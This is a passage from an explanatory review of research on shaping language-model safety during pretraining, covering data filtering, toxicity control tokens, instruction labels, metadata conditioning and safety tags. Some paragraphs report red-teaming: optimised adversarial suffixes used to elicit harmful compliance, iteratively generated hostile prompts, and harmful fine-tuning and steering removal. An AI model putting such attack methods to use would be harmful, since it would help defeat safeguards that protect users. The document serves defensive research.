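| Weak steering | 36.3 | 16.3 | 24.8 | 20.1 | 2.63 | 2.65 |
| Medium steering | 28.3 | 8.2 | 20.4 | 14.3 | 2.72 | 2.85 |
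| Strong steering | 19.8 | 2.6 | 13.3 | 7.1 | 2.88 | 3.23 |
| Fine-tuning | 39.3 | 37.6 | 28.0 | 25.8 | 2.68 | 2.71 |
| DPO | 38.9 | 27.5 | 29.7 | 13.0 | 2.71 | 2.73 |

The model trained on 4chan data was more toxic than the clean model without treatment, but less toxic with every treatment. Steered models became more toxic again once 4chan data exceeded 10%, though they were still less toxic than the steered clean model.

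Steering damages a model's predictions, so the fairest comparison is between settings with a similar loss. On ToxiGen, the 4chan model still scores much lower, with 8.2 at a loss of 2.85 compared with 19.8 at 2.88 for the clean model. On RealToxicityPrompts, the same settings give 14.3 for the 4chan model and 13.3 for the clean model, so the 4chan model has no advantage. The lowest scores in the table come with a loss of 3.23, which means a perplexity of about 25, compared with 14 before steering. DPO is better evidence for the claim, because with it the 4chan model scored less than half as high as the clean model on RealToxicityPrompts, with almost no difference in loss.

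The researchers also attacked the models with 200 harmful requests, adding text that an algorithm had optimised to make a model comply. Under strong steering, the attack succeeded 46% of the time against the clean model and 38.5% against the 4chan model. The difference of 15 requests could be due to chance.

The added posts did little harm to general ability. Average accuracy on eight standard tests stayed at 51% or 52%. With the total amount of text held equal, MMLU accuracy rose from 31.2% with no 4chan data to 32.8% with 20% 4chan data. Random guessing would score 25%, however, so results from models this weak provide only limited evidence.

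Whether this carries over to commercial models is uncertain. Li and colleagues used one small model design and at most 26 billion training tokens, and they advised developers to find the right proportion of toxic text by experiment. The 4chan posts were also an extreme and easily recognised source, unlike the mildly offensive web pages that most filters remove. The experiment shows that adding such a source to clean text can help, but not that ordinary filters do harm. The benefit also depends on keeping the steering on. Anyone who can download the model and switch off the steering gets a more toxic model than if the developer had used clean text.

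### Knowledge and tendencies

Filtering has worked better against specialised knowledge. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) removed documents on biology with possible military uses and pretrained models with 6.9 billion parameters on the rest. The models lacked the targeted knowledge and showed no loss of unrelated abilities. They also resisted up to 10,000 steps of further training, on 300 million tokens, meant to teach them that knowledge. This was over ten times what earlier safeguards had withstood.

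Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, found that filtering pretraining data does not necessarily make a model harder to control. They removed medical tokens from the training text, as a harmless stand-in for dangerous knowledge, and later trained the models to refuse medical questions. These models refused such questions twice as often as an unfiltered model, with no notable increase in refusals of other requests. They suggested that this was because the model only had to distinguish unfamiliar words from familiar ones. Toxicity is harder to separate this way because insults consist largely of words that also appear in harmless text.

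O'Brien and colleagues drew a similar distinction in response to Li's group. They tested models that other researchers had pretrained on text filtered for toxic and other harmful content, and found that these were not consistently better than unfiltered models at resisting harmful further training. A few examples of bad behaviour in a prompt could also make the filtered models behave badly. O'Brien's group speculated that exposing a model to bad examples helps developers control tendencies, such as being toxic or complying with harmful requests, but that filtering is the better defence against precise knowledge found in only a few documents. Welbl's experiment shows that filtering can still make toxic output much rarer in ordinary use. Filtering is less likely to make a model incapable of toxicity, because writing an insult doesn't require rare knowledge.

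## Pretraining with toxicity labels

The first attempt to label toxic text instead of removing it worked poorly. Gehman and colleagues put a control token, either toxic or non-toxic, before each of about 150,000 web documents and trained GPT-2 further on them. When they put the non-toxic token before each prompt, toxicity probability on non-toxic prompts fell only from 48% to 44%. Perplexity on web text rose from 18.04 to 18.91, a larger increase than with DAPT.

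Two features of the test probably limited the effect. Only about 2% of the documents in that corpus scored as toxic, so the model saw perhaps 3,000 toxic examples. Each token also labelled a whole document, including its many harmless sentences. Later experiments labelled far more text, and did so during pretraining.

### How a label changes predictions

An ordinary model has to infer from the context what kind of text it is continuing. Castillo, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Steerable by Design*, write its prediction as a sum over the possible kinds:

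p(next token | context) = Σ p(next token | context, kind) × p(kind | context)

Suppose a slur has a probability of 5% in abusive text and 0.01% in other text. If the context suggests a 10% chance that the text is abusive, the model gives the slur a probability of about 0.5%. If an insult in the context raises that chance to 90%, the slur's probability rises to about 4.5%. A toxicity label replaces this estimate of whether the text is abusive. With a non-toxic label, the slur's probability would ideally be 0.01% in both cases, but in practice an insulting prompt can still partly override the label.

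### Conditional training and its rivals

Korbak and colleagues compared conditional training with four other ways of using toxicity scores in pretraining. They called all five "pretraining with human feedback", but the toxicity scores came from Detoxify, not from people judging the training text.

For a document with sentences x₁ to xₙ, the first three methods below maximise these quantities:

- Ordinary training: log p(x₁, x₂, …, xₙ)
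- Filtering: log p(x₁, x₂, …, xₙ) if the sentences' average toxicity is below a threshold, and 0 otherwise
- Conditional training: log p(c₁, x₁, c₂, x₂, …, cₙ, xₙ)

Here cᵢ is the control token for sentence i. Conditional training works as follows:

1. Detoxify scores every sentence in the training data.
2. Sentences that score at or below about 0.00056 get the token "good", and the rest get "bad".
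3. A random 1% of sentences get no token, so that the model also learns to handle unlabelled text.
4. The model trains on the tokens and sentences together.
5. When the model is in use, its text starts from "good". The researchers block both tokens after that, so the model cannot switch to "bad".

For example, "The meeting starts at nine" might score 0.0004 and get "good", while "Only an idiot would be late" might score 0.97 and get "bad". The threshold is so low that a sentence scoring 0.01 would also get "bad", although almost nobody would find it toxic. The "good" token therefore marks only the cleanest text.

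Unlikelihood training uses the standard objective for sentences below the toxicity threshold. For each token in the other sentences, it maximises log(1 − p) instead of log p, where p is the probability the model assigns to the token. This makes the token less probable.

The last two methods come from reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards. Reward-weighted regression trains on every sentence but gives toxic ones less weight, multiplying each sentence's log probability by e^(−toxicity/β). Korbak's group set β to 1 for toxicity, so a sentence with the highest possible score still counted 37% as much as a harmless one. Advantage-weighted regression also predicts each sentence's score and gives more weight to sentences that are less toxic than predicted.

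### Results in small models

Korbak's group trained models with 124 million parameters, the size of the smallest GPT-2, on 3.32 billion tokens from the Pile. The filtered model was trained on its remaining documents more than once to reach the same total. Each model then generated 4,096 texts without a prompt. The average toxicity score was 0.0141 with ordinary training and 0.0011 with conditional training, a 13-fold reduction. These scores are averages over single texts, so they can't be compared with toxicity probabilities.

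Conditional training did little harm to the model's abilities. To measure these, the researchers calculated how much less probability each model assigned to texts written by GPT-3 than GPT-3 itself did. Of the five methods that used toxicity scores, conditional training stayed closest to GPT-3 and had the lowest toxicity. It scored slightly higher than ordinary training on LAMBADA.

The group also fine-tuned the models on eight language-understanding tasks from GLUE. Ordinary training averaged 72.1, conditional training 71.4 and filtering 71.0, and these gaps are about as large as the variation between repeated runs. Unlikelihood training averaged 68.8. Reward-weighted regression averaged 58.2, compared with 53.4 for a model with no pretraining, and it barely reduced toxicity.

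Filtering was a strong second on the toxicity task and caused a large loss of ability only on the group's two other tasks, which were to avoid revealing personal data and to follow a style guide for Python code. The comparison was slightly uneven because filtering relied on judgements of whole documents, while conditional training used labels on single sentences. Korbak's group had found that sentence labels worked substantially better than document labels, so some of conditional training's advantage may come from its finer labels.

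### Attacks on the labelled models

To test the models against hostile prompts, Korbak's group started with difficult prompts from RealToxicityPrompts. They measured the toxicity of each model's replies, then gave some of the most effective prompts to InstructGPT, OpenAI's instruction-following model, and asked it to write similar ones. They repeated this for ten rounds. For the most effective prompts that the paper lists, the average toxicity of the replies was 0.96 for the ordinary model and 0.16 for the conditional one.

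Models trained with unlikelihood training resisted these attacks best by a wide margin, with a corresponding figure of 0.008, but their accuracy on LAMBADA was very low. No method made a model immune, and average scores were still rising after the tenth round, so a more persistent attacker would probably have raised them further.

Castillo and colleagues tried to make labels harder to override. They replaced "good" and "bad" with 844 features describing the content of the upcoming text, and fed these to a 3-billion-parameter model through a separate channel that the prompt cannot alter. Hostile prompts that overrode other steering methods in comparable models failed against this one. With so many features, developers also don't have to decide before pretraining which few properties they will want to control.

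### Labels from the start or at the end

Korbak's group also tested introducing the labels later in training. They took models that had trained normally on 50% or 90% of the data and used conditional training for the rest. Both were more toxic than the model trained with labels throughout, and the one with labels for only the last 10% was the most toxic. On the personal-data task, for which the paper gives figures, the average score was 0.0013 with labels throughout, 0.0018 with labels for the second half and 0.0023 with labels for the last tenth.

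The late models saw fewer labelled sentences, so the test does not separate the benefit of early labels from the benefit of more labels. Adding two new tokens to a trained model also made it worse for about the first 100 million tokens of further training. The model with labels for only the last tenth of training had about 300 million tokens left, and was recovering for roughly a third of them.

All these models were tiny. Detoxify both labelled the training data and scored the output, so some of the 13-fold reduction may come from the models avoiding words to which Detoxify gives high toxicity scores. The researchers also tried the usual form of reinforcement learning on finished models, but left it out because it gave them worse results than supervised training. The experiment therefore does not show that labels work better than a well-tuned version of that method.

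Researchers have since applied reinforcement learning during pretraining. *Self-Improving Training & Thinking* (Tan, Lanchantin and colleagues, 2026) used a stronger model to rewrite unsafe passages. The stronger model then compared the rewrites with the originals and with the new model's own attempts, and the new model learned to prefer the versions judged best. The text before each passage stayed unsafe, so this trained the new model to continue unsafe text safely. In a 1.4-billion-parameter model, the method improved safety by 14.4% relative to ordinary pretraining from scratch, and by 18.5% when training started from a pretrained model. Both comparisons are with ordinary training, so they do not show whether the method is better than labels.

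### Labels in plain language

A larger test used short English phrases instead of special tokens. Prabhumoye, Patwary and colleagues (2023), in *Adding Instructions during Pretraining*, split a corpus into pieces of 2,000 tokens and scored each piece with Perspective. They then compared three methods:

- INST puts an instruction or description before a piece, such as "This is a non-toxic post."
- MEDA, short for metadata augmentation, puts "toxicity: 0.1" before clean pieces and "toxicity: 0.5" before toxic ones.
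- Filtering removes every piece that scores 0.5 or more and replaces it with non-toxic text.

For both kinds of label, "clean" meant a score below 0.1 and "toxic" meant at least 0.5. Pieces in between got no label. INST also omitted the label from a random 10% of qualifying pieces, so about 65% of all the training text had no label.

The four main models had 357 million or 1.3 billion parameters and were trained on roughly 190 or 300 billion tokens, at least 58 times as many as Korbak's. The researchers also trained some models with 8.3 billion parameters. The table shows toxicity probability across all the prompts in RealToxicityPrompts, with and without a non-toxic label before the prompt, and average accuracy on five language tests. The 1.3-billion-parameter models are the ones with more training data.

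| Method | Parameters | Toxicity, no label in prompt | Toxicity, label in prompt | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 1.3 billion | 37% | – | 54.4% |
| Filtering | 1.3 billion | 31% | – | 54.5% |
| MEDA | 1.3 billion | 34% | 16% | 53.9% |
| INST | 1.3 billion | 34% | 14% | 53.7% |
| Ordinary | 8.3 billion | 35% | – | 64.9% |
| Filtering | 8.3 billion | 28% | – | 64.8% |
| INST | 8.3 billion | 30% | 11% | 65.3% |

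On average across the four main models, INST cut toxicity probability by 61%, MEDA by 54% and filtering by 17%. The INST and MEDA reductions depend on putting the label in the prompt. Without it, INST cut toxicity by only 5% to 10%, less than filtering. A filtered model was trained without the labels, so it cannot benefit from them in the same way.

The filter was also mild, removing only 4% of the text, whereas the non-toxic label marked text with a toxicity score below 0.1. When Prabhumoye and colleagues lowered the filtering threshold to 0.35 for a 357-million-parameter model, the reduction in toxicity grew from 18.5% to 37%. INST still reduced toxicity more in that model, by 59%.

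Labels compare well with the methods applied after pretraining. In models with 357 million parameters, INST cut toxicity probability by 60%, while SGEAT cut it by 38%. Perplexity rose by less than 1% with INST and by 9% with SGEAT. The SGEAT figures come from the earlier paper by Wang and colleagues, so changes in Perspective may account for some of the difference in toxicity.

Longpre and colleagues found that filtering made models worse at recognising toxicity, which would be a reason to prefer labels, but Prabhumoye's results give this little support. The main models were barely better than guessing at recognising offensive text. The 8.3-billion-parameter models scored 54.7 with ordinary training, 61.0 with filtering and 61.7 with INST, where guessing would score 50. Replacing the filtered text with clean text may have prevented the decline that Longpre's group saw.

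Labels also carry over Perspective's biases, as Prabhumoye's group acknowledged. The model still learns from harmless African-American English that scores as toxic, but a non-toxic label will steer it away from writing in the dialect. Anyone who can write the whole prompt can also use the toxic label to request toxic text.

### Partial labels, web addresses and PaLM 2

Developers may not need to label much text. Prabhumoye's group trained versions of INST in which about 7.5% of the pieces had a label, half of them toxic and half clean. With the label in the prompt, toxicity probability still fell by 51% to 60% in the 1.3-billion-parameter models, but by only 27% to 37% in the smaller ones.

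Google used control tokens in PaLM 2, a large language model it released in 2023. According to Korbak's group, the tokens covered only a fraction of the pretraining data and gave good results on toxicity. *Dolma* (2024), a paper on an open training corpus, notes that Google identified the toxic text with Perspective but published too little detail for others to reproduce the method.

Labels can also come from information developers already have. In *Metadata Conditioning Accelerates Language Model Pre-training*, Gao, Wettig and colleagues (2025) put each document's web domain before its text, without using a toxicity classifier. They repeated Korbak's test of unprompted writing on a 1.6-billion-parameter model. Given Wikipedia's domain as a prompt, this model had an average toxicity score several-fold lower than an ordinary model with no domain in its prompt. Adding the domain to the ordinary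 model's prompt also reduced its toxicity, but not by as much.

The method also improved general ability. The labelled model matched the average accuracy of an ordinary model trained on 50% more text. However, a model that had seen only labelled documents did badly without a label, and its accuracy on one set of science questions fell from 42.7% to 28.8%. Gao and colleagues avoided this by leaving out the labels for the last 10% of training.

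### Tags combined with rewritten text

In *Safety Pretraining*, Maini, Goyal and colleagues (2025) combined labels with several other changes to the data. They targeted much more than toxicity, including fraud, hacking, disinformation and physical harm. They rated the harmfulness of web text from 0 to 5, with the help of classifiers based on an OpenAI model's ratings, and trained 1.7-billion-parameter models on different versions of the data.

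They had a language model rewrite moderately harmful text as educational material that explained the risks. They turned the most harmful text into conversations in which an assistant refuses a request, and then turned those conversations into moral lessons. They also inserted a warning tag at random places in harmful text, so that the tags made up 5% of its length.

The developers steer the model away from producing the warning tag, rather than prompting it for safe text as with Korbak's "good" token. At each step, a search procedure called SafeBeam considers several possible continuations, discards the half most likely to be followed by the tag, and keeps the most probable of the rest.

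The main test measured how often a model complied with harmful requests. All the models first received safety training, which brought compliance close to zero. The researchers then fine-tuned them on school mathematics problems, which are harmless but can weaken earlier safety training. The table shows compliance after this step and average accuracy on nine general tests, where the paper reports it.

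| Pretraining data | Harmful requests answered | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| All the web text | 38.8% | 42.8% |
| Only the safest text | 43.8% | 42.7% |
| Safest text and rewritten text | 33.6% | 43.5% |
| The same, with refusals | 25.1% | – |
| The same, with refusals and moral lessons | 20.0% | 42.9% |
| All of these, with tags and SafeBeam | 8.4% | – |

Filtering alone made the models more likely to comply with harmful requests, which Maini and colleagues thought was because the models had never seen harmful text. This is consistent with Welbl's finding that filtering reduces insults, because helping with fraud is a different behaviour from writing a slur. The tags and SafeBeam together reduced compliance from 20.0% to 8.4%. The paper's introduction mentions a modest increase in refusals of harmless requests, but its results section reports no loss of helpfulness.

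When the researchers added tags only after ordinary pretraining, compliance was about 30%, and they concluded that tags need to be present during pretraining. However, they compared this with a figure of 8%, which appears to come from the model that was also trained on the rewritten text, refusals and moral lessons. Since those reduced compliance to 20% without any tags, the timing of the tags can explain only part of the gap.

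Some of the same researchers later varied the timing in *When Should We Introduce Safety Interventions During Pretraining?* (Sam, Goyal and colleagues, 2026). They first trained models on safe text alone, then introduced the rewritten text, refusals and tags after 0%, 20% or 60% of the training tokens. Starting at 20% or 60% often gave the safest model with ordinary text generation, but starting at 0% was best with SafeBeam, which relies on the tags. Average accuracy on general tests was also highest when starting at 0%, at 37.2%, compared with 35.6% when starting at 60%.

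The benefit of waiting does not necessarily conflict with Korbak's results, because the models had read different text before the change. Korbak's late-labelled models had already trained on toxic text without labels, whereas Sam and colleagues used only safe text in the first phase. Korbak's group also used labels when generating text, and Sam's group likewise found an early start best in that situation.
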